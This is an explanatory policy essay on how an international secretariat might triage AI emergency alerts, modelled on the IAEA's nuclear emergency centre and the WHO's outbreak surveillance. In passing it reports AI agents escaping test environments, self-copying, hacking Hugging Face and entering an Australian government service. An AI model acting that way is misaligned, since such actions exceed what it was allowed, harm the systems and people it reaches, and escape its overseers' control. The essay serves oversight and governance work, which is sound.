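# Technical triage of AI emergency alerts by an international secretariat

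## What a triage desk must decide, and why AI alerts are hard to judge

Technical triage of AI emergency alerts is the quick sorting of warnings about AI systems by how believable they are and how much harm they point to. An alert is any message telling an international body that an AI emergency has happened, is happening or may be about to happen. It might come from a government, the company that built the system, a hospital whose computers have stopped working, or an anonymous source. A secretariat, the permanent staff of an international organisation as distinct from its member states, would read it. As of early December 2026, no international secretariat appears to do this job for AI, though nuclear and health bodies have done something similar for decades.

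The staff on duty must decide within hours whether to drop an alert, keep watching it, ask for more information, or escalate it for an international response, which may mean waking government officials at night. They base this decision on two estimates that are easily confused. Credibility is how likely the alert is to be true, given the available evidence. Severity is how much harm the event has done or could do, including across borders. The distinction matters because a poorly supported report of a catastrophe can deserve more attention than a well-documented report of a minor event.

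### Five tasks that look like one

Suppose a message arrives at two o'clock on a Sunday morning. The sender claims to be a small country's cybersecurity agency and reports that an AI agent has broken into the scheduling systems of four hospitals and is copying itself to machines abroad. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model takes actions on computers by itself, rather than only answering questions. The sender names the model's developer, the company that builds and runs it, and says the developer has not released the model.

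The duty officer first authenticates the message by confirming that it comes from the sender it names. The officer ignores the telephone number in the message and calls the country's contact point, the office a state has named to send and answer alerts at any hour. This takes minutes and requires no knowledge of AI. It does very little to establish whether the alert is correct, since a genuine agency can be mistaken and a correct alert may come from an engineer who stays anonymous.

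The officer then begins the triage itself, asking whether a current model could do what the message describes, whether the agency saw the copying itself or heard about it from someone else, and what would follow if the story were true. Here the severity is high even if the credibility is moderate, because hospitals are involved and the agent may be spreading. The officer would probably ask for more information at once, and might warn neighbouring countries before anyone knows whether the story is true.

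Verification means confirming that the event described in the alert took place. In this case, it requires establishing both that hospital scheduling systems are down and that an AI agent brought them down. Hospital staff can confirm the outage by telephone, but the call won't establish that an AI agent caused it.

A full assessment takes days and requires several kinds of specialist, who work out which machines the agent reached, whether it is still running, whether the developer can stop it and what it might do next. Their findings replace the officer's first guess at severity. An investigation after the event is meant to establish how the model got out of its test environment, which safeguard failed and who was responsible. That can take months and still end in dispute. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London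 policy institute Chatham House, that thin evidence on the origins of COVID-19 left room for rival accounts, which fed political division and conspiracy theories.

Triage, and sometimes escalation, in practice has to start before verification finishes, so the officer often has to act on an unconfirmed claim.

### Missed emergencies and false alarms

Triage staff can err by holding back an alert about a real emergency or by escalating a false alarm to governments. With the same evidence, they can change only how much suspicion they require before escalating, and lowering that threshold usually means fewer missed emergencies but more false alarms.

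A triage rule that catches more real emergencies usually also raises more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive in a year and 5 concern real emergencies. A strict rule that catches 80% of the real ones and wrongly escalates 5% of the rest will catch 4, miss 1 and produce about 50 false alarms. A looser rule that catches all 5 but wrongly escalates 20% of the rest will produce about 199 false alarms. Because real emergencies are rare, more than nine in ten calls to governments would be false alarms even under the strict rule.

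The threshold for escalating an alert should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. If *p* is the probability that the alert is true, *M* is the harm from missing a real emergency and *F* is the harm from a false alarm, then staying silent has an expected harm of *pM* and escalating has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*. Escalating does less expected harm when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*). If missing an emergency is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the staff should escalate any alert with more than a 1% chance of being true.

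That argument for a very low alarm threshold is too simple. *F* changes as false alarms accumulate, because officials who have repeatedly been woken for nothing will respond more slowly to the next alert. *M* is smaller if nobody could have acted on the warning. A false alarm about AI could also do damage itself. In EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Christopher LaRoche warns that Washington and Beijing lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice, so one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

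Legislators settle part of the trade-off before any alert arrives, when they decide what counts as an incident. In December 2025, the nonprofit The Future Society gathered 36 experts from 12 countries in London to discuss serious AI incidents. According to its account, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, participants thought that reporting duties could be too narrow and leave out near misses and early warnings, or too broad and overwhelm the reader with irrelevant reports. Some definitions cover only proven damage, while others include hazards that haven't hurt anyone yet. Some leave out deliberate misuse of a system that worked as designed. Some participants supported tying the duty to severity, with compulsory reports for severe incidents and a voluntary channel for near misses. This would reduce the number of reports, but an officer would still have to decide which category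 a half-understood message belongs in.

Watching an alert or asking for more information delays the decision so that the desk can gather evidence. Only better evidence can reduce both errors at once, so triage depends heavily on where the evidence is and who can get it.

### Why the evidence is hard to reach

A reactor leak produces evidence that the plant's operator doesn't control. Radiation monitors in other countries can detect the release, as Swedish ones did after Chernobyl in 1986, and the emergency centre of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can compare their readings with what a government reports. In an outbreak, an independent laboratory can test samples from patients.

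The best evidence about an AI event is usually on the developer's own computers. Logs record which commands the system ran and when. Transcripts, also called traces, record what the agent read, wrote and did at each step, and may be the only way to tell whether it was pursuing a goal or made a mistake. With the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, an expert can run the model again and see whether it repeats the behaviour. According to Chatham House, private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do, how they behave and how they fail. In the hospital example, the victims' server records could show that something got in and what it did there, but they might well not show what sent it.

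AI also has no equivalent of a radiation monitor. The closest substitute Chatham House proposes is for third parties to watch AI systems through their public interfaces for unusual patterns, much as financial regulators watch a market before they inspect a firm. Chatham House acknowledges that such monitoring is insufficient and gives only partial visibility. It gives even less visibility into unreleased models, which have no public interface to watch.

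Developers use new models internally before release, and The Future Society notes that dangerous behaviour often first appears at that stage, which outside documentation rules did not reach. Laws in California and the European Union now require some incident reports, though these go to their own authorities. Outsiders may wait months to learn of an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, during what EconoTimes describes as an internal training and evaluation exercise. Australia's prime minister disclosed the breach on 23 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Australian server records could presumably test part of that statement,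 but a full check would need OpenAI's record of what the model did.

In other alerts, AI involvement is only suspected. A skilled human intruder, a less skilled one with an AI tool and an AI agent acting alone may all leave similar traces on a victim's machines. The Future Society reports that investigators often can't determine which AI system was involved, how it had been modified or where else it is running. The developer understands the model and the business that deployed it sees what it does in use, but confidentiality clauses in their contracts typically stop each from seeing the other's data. The harm may also occur in one country while the model comes from a second and runs on computers in a third.

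AI alerts are in some ways easier to handle than reactor accidents or outbreaks. A developer can send logs across the world in seconds, and one willing to help might answer within an hour a question that would take accident inspectors months. A developer can also switch off a model that runs only on its own machines. Outside experts can test open-weight models themselves, since anyone can download them, but no single company holds the logs and nobody can recall the copies. Much of the difficulty therefore depends on who is willing to give whom access to the evidence, and how quickly.

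### Where things stood in late 2026

On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held a meeting that the Center on International Cooperation calls the Council's first focused specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Two months earlier, OpenAI agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that all four invited speakers wanted more sharing of information about incidents. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast and accurate systems to report and classify incidents, and for secure channels between governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic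 proposed a notification system for incidents significant to global security. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested making companies share full agent traces. Delangue's proposal bears most directly on verification, because a notification system alone would deliver the developer's account sooner without giving anyone the means to check it.

Other speakers, including those from the United States and Russia, which both have a veto in the Council, were wary of anything resembling a world regulator. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. Russia's deputy envoy said that each state should decide on its own controls, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

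The proposals from Chatham House, published in March, avoid some of this by not waiting for a treaty. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents before a crisis, under its existing mandate. For technical help, the paper favours rapid-response teams from the national institutes of allied countries. These government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test advanced AI and already have working agreements with leading developers. The paper suggests that a formal international organisation for crisis response may be feasible later.

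This order of work is sensible, but while a protocol can specify whom a UN office should call, someone still has to judge the answer. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves think international institutions lack both the speed and the technical capacity to keep up with AI. Teams built on trust between allies would also struggle with an alert about a model from outside the alliance.

Several other initiatives began in the second half of 2026, but none is known to have produced a working desk. In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China describes as a body to promote cooperation and global governance (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). In September, the United States and China agreed on a direct channel for AI incidents. EconoTimes reported that by mid-November neither government had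 said publicly who would staff it, what would count as reportable or what should happen after an alert.

In September, more than 20 leaders, including those of Finland and Norway, also called for shared incident reporting and a possible UN-backed institution (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a more modest voluntary pilot in which countries would report AI failures and near misses to one another, starting from shared categories. Expert talks are to follow, with no timetable (EconoTimes, *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*, 2026). On 9 November, governments, researchers and AI companies meeting in Paris pledged to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026).

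Any of these could end up feeding alerts to a permanent staff, who would face the Sunday-morning message much as described above. An officer can authenticate it by telephone. A specialist on staff could judge whether the story is technically plausible and what it would mean for other countries if true. But even an expert can't establish whether the named model did it without the developer's records or help from an institute that has seen them. Before hiring anyone, a secretariat needs to know which of these judgements require its own experts and which depend on someone else's access.

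## How the IAEA judges a nuclear emergency report

Since 2005 the IAEA has handled reports of nuclear and radiological emergencies through one office, the Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna. Its staff face much the same problem as the duty officer with the Sunday-morning message. They have to form a view within hours about an installation that someone else runs in a sovereign state, and most of their information comes from that state's authorities. However, they have help that an AI desk would lack.

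### The centre in Vienna

The centre has 29 permanent experts and more than 200 staff on standby for a major emergency, according to the IAEA article *From Preparedness to Resilience* (October 2024), which seems to give the latest published count. Besides triage, the 29 experts train emergency planners, help countries review their preparations and coordinate plans with other international organisations, so fewer than 29 are free to judge an incoming alert.

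The centre can be reached at any hour, but its specialists aren't normally there overnight. Under the IAEA's (2020) operations manual for emergency assessments, the UN security control centre at the same site serves as the 24-hour warning point. A security officer may therefore be the first person to handle a message that arrives at night, and doesn't need nuclear training to telephone the people on call.

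Seven people are on call at any hour: the emergency response manager, four specialists, and two people who handle public information and logistics. Between them, the specialists cover nuclear installations, radiation safety, nuclear security and external events (hazards from outside a plant, such as earthquakes). These fields roughly match the ways a nuclear emergency can begin, so no single duty officer has to understand them all.

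The centre has three levels of activation. At the everyday level, on-call officers deal with whatever arrives. For a more serious event, the centre moves to basic or full response, and trained technical staff start working as a team. In full response, they work around the clock and have dedicated telephone and email connections to the country where the accident happened. A steering group under the Director General handles policy questions.

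The reporting system is based on the Early Notification Convention, a treaty that states agreed after the Chernobyl accident. It obliges a country to report a nuclear accident that could affect other countries. Reporting smaller events is voluntary, though the IAEA encourages it. Countries send their reports through a secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). A second system, the International Radiation Monitoring Information System (IRMIS), displays radiation readings from member states in colours that indicate whether people should shelter or leave. The Response and Assistance Network (RANET) is a register of experts and equipment that countries are prepared to lend. The IAEA counts more than 1,500 users of its emergency platforms in 173 member states and 21 international organisations.

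### From first message to agreed statement

Under the IAEA manual, when a government declares a general emergency, the most serious class, at a nuclear power plant, its contact point should notify the centre within two hours of learning about the emergency. The centre aims to acknowledge the message within 15 minutes and to call the country back on its official emergency number within 30.

That call authenticates the message. The manual also refers to verifying the message, which means only making sure that the centre has understood it properly. This is a much weaker check than confirming that the accident happened, but it is probably enough, since a government has little reason to invent an accident at its own reactor. The sender of an AI alert, by contrast, may be a victim of the system or a rival of its developer.

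The centre warns other countries before it has worked out what is happening. It publishes the notification on USIE and alerts every state within 1,000 kilometres of the power plant, or within 50 kilometres if the accident is at a research reactor. Staff then follow up with any state that hasn't confirmed receipt. The manual states that the IAEA's own assessment must not delay this exchange of information.

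The centre's technical team needs data from the accident country to produce the interpretation. The IAEA collects as much as it can beforehand in databases of what it calls static technical parameters, such as diagrams of a reactor, its normal operating temperatures and the pressure its containment building can withstand. During the emergency, staff then need to ask only for what has changed, such as whether a safety system is working. The manual recommends keeping the call for extra data to five minutes, with technical experts at both ends. The two sides also agree how often the country will send updates, and a report of "no change" counts as an update.

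The team puts these data through standard tools. The Reactor Assessment Tool, for example, can show the state of a damaged reactor in plain language and colour-coded diagrams. The centre first asks the country to run the tool and send the output. If the country can't, IAEA staff enter the figures. They also get forecasts from specialised weather centres of where the wind will carry any release, and compare the information they have with the IAEA's safety standards.

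If the team needs help, it can call on countries that have registered advanced assessment skills in RANET. The centre sends these experts the accident country's data and asks for their own assessment and forecast. They may know a particular reactor type better than anyone at the IAEA. But since they work largely from the same figures, they can catch errors in the IAEA's reasoning more easily than errors in the data.

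The IAEA then leads a discussion with the helpers and drafts a joint statement. A helper that disagrees can drop out, in which case the statement doesn't mention its support. The draft goes to the accident country, which has 30 minutes to comment unless the two sides agree otherwise. IAEA staff make minor corrections directly, such as adding a newer reading. The technical teams discuss larger disagreements on a call. If that fails, the matter goes to the Director General's steering group, which consults senior officials in the country. Once there is consensus, the centre publishes the statement, and the process starts again as new data come in.

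Agreeing the text with the accident country lets its engineers, who have the latest measurements, spot mistakes, and it keeps people living near the plant from hearing contradictory advice. It also gives the government under scrutiny a large say in what the IAEA tells everyone else. The manual's publication step covers only statements the parties have agreed on, so a country that kept objecting could presumably delay the IAEA's judgement for some time, although it couldn't stop other states from posting their own radiation readings.

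### When the tip comes from outside

Journalists and other governments can also start the process. The centre then first checks with the country where the emergency reportedly happened, which is harder when that country hasn't been identified.

On 26 June 2020, journalists asked the IAEA about a tweet from the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban, which had detected unusual radioactive particles at a station in Sweden. According to the IAEA's *Ruthenium and Cesium detections in air in Europe* (2020), the agency wrote the next day to 44 countries in the European region. It asked each whether it had taken measurements, whether any event on its territory could explain the particles, and whether the IAEA could name the country when answering the press.

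By 2 July, 37 of the 44 countries the centre had asked had answered, and ten others had reported without being asked. Estonia, Finland and Sweden had found higher levels than usual, but no country admitted to a release.

The IAEA's experts could still narrow down the origin by elimination. Caesium-134 loses half its radioactivity in about two years and caesium-137 in about thirty, so the ratio between them indicates roughly how long ago the material left a reactor. From this ratio and the mix of other substances, the experts thought a fuel-processing plant or a spent-fuel storage pool unlikely. They ruled out a mishandled radioactive source. The material probably came from a reactor that was running or undergoing maintenance. The levels were far too low to hurt anyone.

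The centre couldn't name the reactor, which according to the report was impossible unless the country responsible came forward. But within a week of a press question, it had established most of what mattered for triage: that the event was real, that it was harmless, and what sort of installation had probably caused it.

### What Fukushima changed

The IAEA didn't always have the job of giving its own view of an accident. When an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power plant in March 2011, the IAEA already had technical procedures for assessing reactor accidents. It had published several in the late 1990s, and its staff used them in exercises and real emergencies.

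According to the IAEA manual, the agency's earlier response roles were to pass on official information, arrange assistance on request, inform the public and coordinate with other organisations. They did not include forecasting how an accident might develop or assessing how far its effects might reach, so it was hard for the agency to tell a worried neighbouring country much beyond what the accident country had already reported.

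In September 2011 the member states unanimously adopted an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety, in which they asked the secretariat to analyse the available information during a nuclear emergency and provide a "prognosis of possible scenarios". The request at first concerned power plants, but in 2013 the IAEA's General Conference made clear that it covered every kind of nuclear or radiological emergency.

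The main change was to the mandate. Most of the technical knowledge already existed, and the accident country still supplied the data and remained responsible for making its own assessment and protecting its people. Anyone setting up an AI desk would also have to settle its mandate early. If member states allow a secretariat only to relay messages, its experts can't tell a neighbouring government that a runaway agent will probably reach its hospitals next, even if they have good grounds for thinking so.

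### The Japan earthquake of 1 January 2024

Most alerts are presumably much less dramatic than Fukushima. At 07:10 UTC (08:10 in Vienna) on 1 January 2024, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck Ishikawa in Japan. Just over an hour later, according to the IAEA article, the centre's emergency response manager received a message through USIE that the earthquake might have affected six nuclear power plants.

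Japan inspected the plants and found no damage that compromised their functions. At midday the centre received an update that all of the country's plants were operating normally. It posted the update on USIE, and other countries received it within seconds. The IAEA also said on social media that it was in touch with the Japanese authorities and that there was no cause for concern.

People in Japan had done all the inspecting, but other governments had reason to trust the IAEA, and it gave them a reassuring answer on a public holiday without each having to call Tokyo. Japan had reported early, before anyone knew of any harm. If its report had missed a serious leak, radiation monitors would probably have detected it fairly soon, which must make it easier for the IAEA to pass on what a government tells it.

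### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In late September 2017, monitoring stations across Europe began detecting ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal produced when nuclear fuel splits. The IAEA asked its member states for their readings. It received about 400, according to *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, a notice from ASN, the French nuclear safety authority.

The centre circulated its findings on USIE on 13 October. Someone later leaked them, and the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International quoted them. Thirty-six countries had sent measurements, and all of them denied having had an accident that could explain the cloud. Nine more countries that couldn't measure it also denied having had one. The IAEA's experts ruled out a power plant because the ruthenium had turned up without the other substances that a damaged reactor would release. They also found that no satellite carrying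 ruthenium-106 had fallen to Earth in that period. The amounts in the air posed no danger to health. The IAEA couldn't conclude where the cloud had come from without a report from the country responsible.

National institutes went further and estimated where the release came from. IRSN, France's institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety, used weather data to simulate releases from different places and compared the results with 368 measurements from 28 European countries. Its *Detection of Ruthenium-106 in France and in Europe* (9 November 2017) placed the most plausible source between the Volga and the Urals, in Russia. Germany's radiation protection office also considered the southern Urals a highly probable source, though it couldn't exclude other parts of southern Russia.

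Suspicion fell on Mayak, a plant in the Urals that reprocesses nuclear fuel. The IAEA's October findings had listed just two readings from Russia, one showing no ruthenium and one showing very little. On 21 November Russia's weather service drew attention to samples from two posts within 100 kilometres of Mayak, where ruthenium levels had reached 986 and 440 times those of the previous month. The head of the service insisted that it had put the data on its website on 13 October and that the data didn't reveal the source. Mayak and Rosatom, the state nuclear company, denied any accident.

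Neither denials nor further analysis settled the matter. By February 2018, IRSN (2018) considered an incident at Mayak, during work on spent fuel that had cooled for about two years, one possible explanation. The Russian regulator replied that its inspections had found no incident. A Russian-led scientific commission with European members met twice that year without reaching a joint conclusion. The European regulators' group, ENSREG, asked to take measurements on site but didn't receive a positive answer (*2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*). The release was still undeclared three years after the cloud appeared, when *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) was published. It compared stable isotopes of ruthenium caught in air filters and found them consistent with civilian nuclear activity.

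IRSN may have been able to point to a region when the IAEA wouldn't partly because its analysis came almost four weeks later, and measurements had kept arriving. The IAEA's *Status of Measurements of Ru-106 and Ru-103 in Europe* (2017), a list of readings with places and sampling times, was still growing in late November. But the IAEA took the same position in 2020, and an agency with its expertise could probably have obtained a similar simulation. An organisation that depends on governments for its data, and whose members include the suspect, has good reason to be careful about accusing one. A national institute has more freedom, though other countries may discount its findings for political reasons. A secretariat would probably face the same difficulty as the IAEA if an AI alert pointed towards a laboratory in a powerful member state.

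The centre can also learn something when the country concerned sends little information. During the attacks on Iran in early 2026, the IAEA (2026) assigned a dedicated team to possible radiation emergencies, although the conflict had limited communications. That March, the IAEA (2026) told its board that radiation in the countries bordering Iran remained at its usual level. This was useful evidence against a large release, though it couldn't show whether a building had been hit. In June the centre was still working around the clock, with experts ready to travel to the region, according to the IAEA (2026).

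### How much of this would work for AI

The IAEA's own experts mostly interpret data that other people have collected. Japanese inspectors examined the plants in 2024, and national monitoring stations supplied the ruthenium readings. The experts in Vienna still have to know what to ask 44 governments, and to recognise that the absence of certain substances rules out a reactor. A small group can do this for the whole world because it doesn't have to run the monitors or inspect every plant itself. It can also draw on 200 colleagues in a large agency full of nuclear specialists. A new AI secretariat wouldn't have such colleagues unless someone lent them.

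One might object that a few dozen generalists in Vienna can judge these reports only because others have already done the hard work of making nuclear accidents comparable, and that nobody has done this for AI. Reactors come in a limited number of designs and run for decades. Countries share safety standards, and radiation monitors can be used to check what governments report.

Much of this is right, but AI doesn't lack all three to the same degree.

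Nuclear and AI designs differ partly in how quickly they change. The pressure a containment building can withstand will be the same next year, whereas a developer may replace a model within months and change its safeguards or its access to tools even sooner. But few companies build the most capable systems, so a secretariat could ask each of them to file basic facts in advance: which models it is running, including unreleased ones, what they can access, which logs it keeps and who can shut them down at night. The companies would have to agree to this, and the files would need constant updating, but the IAEA's division between what it can collect beforehand and what it must ask during an emergency would work well for AI too.

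Shared standards are missing too, but governments could write a common definition of an AI incident if they wanted to. It wouldn't have to be perfect, since even nuclear authorities describe emergencies in different ways. IAEA staff can look up a country's classification scheme in a database the agency keeps.

The lack of monitors has no such obvious remedy. Forecasting would also be harder. Radioactive material decays at a known rate and travels with the wind, so the IAEA can estimate where it will be tomorrow. There is no comparably reliable way to predict what an AI agent will do next, even with all its logs.

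Monitors also allowed the IAEA to judge severity without knowing the cause. In 2017 the readings showed how much ruthenium was in the air, so IAEA staff could tell every government in Europe that it was harmless without knowing who had released it. A hospital's server records can't show how far an AI intrusion has spread. The agent could be on one other machine or ten thousand, and the desk would need the developer's help, or reports from other victims, to find out.

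## How the WHO sorts signals of disease outbreaks

The IAEA usually starts from a government's message about a plant whose location is known. Analysts at the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, are more likely to start from a local news story about fever deaths in a district where no patients have been tested yet. Their systems receive hundreds of thousands of items every week, nearly all of them irrelevant, and much of the work is finding the few that justify calling a government.

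A signal is an item of information that may point to a health threat, and it becomes an event once the WHO verifies it. Teams in Geneva and the six regional offices look for signals every day of the year. This method is called event-based surveillance because it relies on reports of unusual happenings rather than routine case counts from clinics. It covers more than infections, and in one week of June 2026 the signals included yellow fever, a mass death of seals, botulism from infant formula and a missing radioactive source.

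### From a news story to a risk assessment

The WHO does most of its searching in Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system that collects text from news sites, social media, government pages and expert groups. More than 110 countries use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. An EIOS newsletter describes two attempts to improve what analysts see: a relevance score that lets them filter out irrelevant material, and software that transcribes radio broadcasts, which should help where local radio carries the news first. The WHO also receives reports by email from field staff and aid groups, and through a warning system for animal diseases that it shares with two other international organisations.

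To show what happens next, WHO staff describe an analyst in Geneva who finds an article about unexpected deaths in the north of "country X", among people with fever, vomiting and diarrhoea (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023, *Global public health intelligence*). The analyst suspects cholera, looks for other reports and compares the numbers with past years. Cholera doesn't normally occur in that area, and the share of patients dying is high even for cholera. Software can put the article near the top of a list, but someone still has to recognise that these deaths are unusual.

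After talking to the WHO's cholera specialists, the analyst can discard the item, watch it for up to a week or two, or ask for more information. In this case the analyst asks for more information, and the regional office passes the request to the WHO's office in the country, which confirms the story with the health ministry the next day. The country's National Focal Point, the health equivalent of a contact point, also sends a formal notification with newer data showing that the outbreak is spreading.

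Staff then do an initial risk assessment of every event. They consider how badly it could affect public health, whether it could cross borders, whether it could lead to restrictions on trade or travel, and whether it is unusual. They repeat the assessment whenever new information arrives.

The spread and the high death rate in country X justify a rapid risk assessment, which is more thorough and in this example takes two to three days. Staff ask how dangerous the event is to human health, how likely it is to spread, and whether the country might be unable to control it. For each question, they combine the likelihood of harm with its severity and write down their reasons. They then assign a level of risk for the country, the region and the world. An unknown cause is among the other grounds for a rapid assessment, so staff don't have to identify the disease before judging how bad it could get.

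The WHO makes this assessment independently, whereas the IAEA tries to agree on its statement with the country where the accident happened. According to the WHO's *Rapid risk assessment* page, one purpose of the assessment is to advise the Director-General on whether to convene an Emergency Committee of outside experts. In the cholera example, the WHO warns other governments through a closed website and later releases a public report.

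### How many signals survive

The WHO's teams scanned about 666,000 raw items from 15 to 21 June 2026, according to its *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026). Thirty-six met the threshold for closer analysis, and 33 remained after staff set aside repeats and updates. The teams escalated 23 for operational attention, verified four new events and published one rapid risk assessment, on yellow fever. The following week they scanned about 760,000 items, escalated 19 and verified five events. The week after, they scanned 672,000, escalated eight and verified two.

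Some of the verified events probably began as signals in earlier weeks, so these figures only approximate the share of items that pass each stage. Over the three weeks, there were roughly 190,000 items for each verified event. Only about 25 items a week reached detailed analysis, which is why a fairly small number of specialists can handle the volume.

Annual figures are harder to compare. The WHO's *Strengthening the global architecture for health emergency prevention, preparedness, response and resilience* (2025) reports over 1.2 million signals and 494 verified threats for 2024. The teams now scan more signals than that in two weeks, so the WHO must have changed what it counts as a signal. *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in 2025 the WHO assessed 472 events of possible international importance and substantiated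 396 of them.

*Embedding public health intelligence into the global public health architecture* (Saad Duque, Greene-Cramer and colleagues, 2024) reports 52 rapid risk assessments in 2023, a year in which the WHO recorded 365 events. The median over the previous two decades was 280 events a year. The Western Pacific office alone recorded 2,396 events from July 2008 to June 2017, or about 266 a year, so it evidently used a broader definition of an event than the global database.

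Of 7,321 events that staff entered in the database between 2001 and 2020, WHO (2022) counts 68% as substantiated. Another 15% were not outbreaks, because the number of cases was within the normal range, and staff discarded 7% because they expected no international risk. A further 5% could not be verified because the national authorities never supplied the information. Most of the rest had no final designation.

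At least a fifth of these suspicions were false alarms, which is much better than the nine in ten in the earlier example of 1,000 AI alerts. The WHO manages this by doing the easiest checks first, such as comparing a story with last year's figures, which an analyst can do without contacting anyone. But the database leaves out outbreaks that nobody noticed, and a desk that asked fewer questions would look more accurate on this measure while missing more outbreaks.

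### What the regulations let the WHO ask

The WHO can require a government to respond to local news reports of a possible outbreak. This power comes from the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country. States revised the treaty in 2005, partly because the 2003 SARS outbreak had shown how poorly they detected outbreaks and shared information about them.

Under Article 6, a state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern", the formal term for a health emergency that threatens other countries. Annex 2 tells officials how to decide. Four diseases require notification even if there is only one case: smallpox, polio from wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. For other events, officials answer four questions:

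- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

A state must notify the WHO if the answer to any two of these questions is yes. States must always apply the questions to some diseases, including cholera and Ebola.

The questions are crude, but a health official can answer them at night with incomplete data, and two officials in different countries are reasonably likely to reach the same answer. Something similar might work for AI, although a list of named diseases is easier to keep up to date than a list of named models.

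If the state hasn't notified anyone, Article 9 allows the WHO to use reports from other sources, such as newspapers, charities or neighbouring countries, provided that it tries to verify them with the state before acting on them. Article 10 requires the state to respond within 24 hours, though an acknowledgement alone counts as an initial reply. If the state turns down the WHO's offer to help assess the event and the risk is serious enough, the WHO can share what it knows with other states.

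Governments often miss the deadline, and the treaty has no penalty for this. The WHO sent 255 verification requests in 2025 and got a response to only 61% of them within 24 hours. Ramakrishnan points out that the WHO's report to member states didn't explain what had happened to the other 100 or so. Many responses were also late in 2020, when states in the Americas answered 62% of requests on time, their highest rate on record, while European states answered 88%, according to the WHO. The WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), its annual report for 2023, also mentions continued delays.

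The WHO has staff in 147 countries and territories, and Hamblion and colleagues explain that these staff and their local networks can verify a signal while the official answer is still pending. Even so, Saad Duque and colleagues call verification one of the steps that limit the speed of the whole process, especially in remote places and war zones. When it goes well, a team can inform others within hours of detecting a signal.

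An AI secretariat could ask its member states for an equivalent of Articles 9 and 10. I think permission to act on a newspaper report would be among its most useful powers. The duty to reply would help less, because the government that had to reply may know no more than the newspaper reported. It would have to get its answer from the developer, and the secretariat would have no local office to ask instead.

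Amendments to the regulations took effect on 19 September 2025, although 11 states rejected them. The amendments create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", require each country to name a national authority to coordinate its duties under the treaty, and set up a committee of member states to oversee implementation. Member states turned down a proposed "early action alert" for events that fall short of an international emergency. This may have been the most useful proposal for people doing triage, since it would have let the Director-General raise a formal alarm on weaker evidence.

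### Ebola in 2014

By late March 2014, the WHO had no reason to doubt that Ebola was in West Africa. A laboratory had found the virus in samples from Guinea, and the Guinean government had notified the WHO. The outbreak had probably begun the previous December. Within days of the notification, there were confirmed cases in Guinea's capital and in Liberia, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, which was treating patients, warned that the epidemic was unprecedented.

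The WHO underestimated the severity of the outbreak. Its staff couldn't tell how many people were infected, partly because some families hid sick relatives from the response teams. Reported cases in Guinea fell for a time in the spring, which made it look as if the outbreak was ending. The Director-General didn't declare an international emergency until 8 August, when more than 900 people had died.

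In 2015, an independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, reviewed the WHO's performance. It found that experienced staff had warned early on that the situation was serious, but senior leaders either hadn't received the warnings or hadn't understood their significance. The panel also concluded that the WHO had neither the capacity nor the culture to run a full emergency response. A second panel, from Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, wanted a standing committee, protected from political pressure, to take over declaring emergencies.

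The WHO already employed people who understood the danger, but they lacked a reliable way to get a decision, so more disease experts in Geneva would probably not have made much difference. In 2016 the member states set up the Health Emergencies Programme, which was meant to give emergency work a single budget and a single line of authority.

### The first days of COVID-19

Detection worked much better in Wuhan. On 31 December 2019, EIOS picked up a report of unexplained pneumonia in the city, and the WHO's office in China found a notice from the local health commission. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January, a public holiday, and asked again the next day. On 3 January, slightly later than Article 10 allows, the authorities reported 44 patients with pneumonia of unknown cause.

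On 5 January the WHO told other governments and the public about the outbreak, and passed on the Chinese investigators' preliminary finding that there was no evidence of significant transmission between people.

Whether the virus was spreading between people mattered most for assessing severity, and the WHO couldn't check this. Its experts would have needed to know whether patients' relatives, doctors or nurses were falling ill, and that information was in Wuhan's hospitals. China publicly confirmed transmission between people on 20 January. The Emergency Committee met two days later and was divided, and the Director-General declared an international emergency on 30 January.

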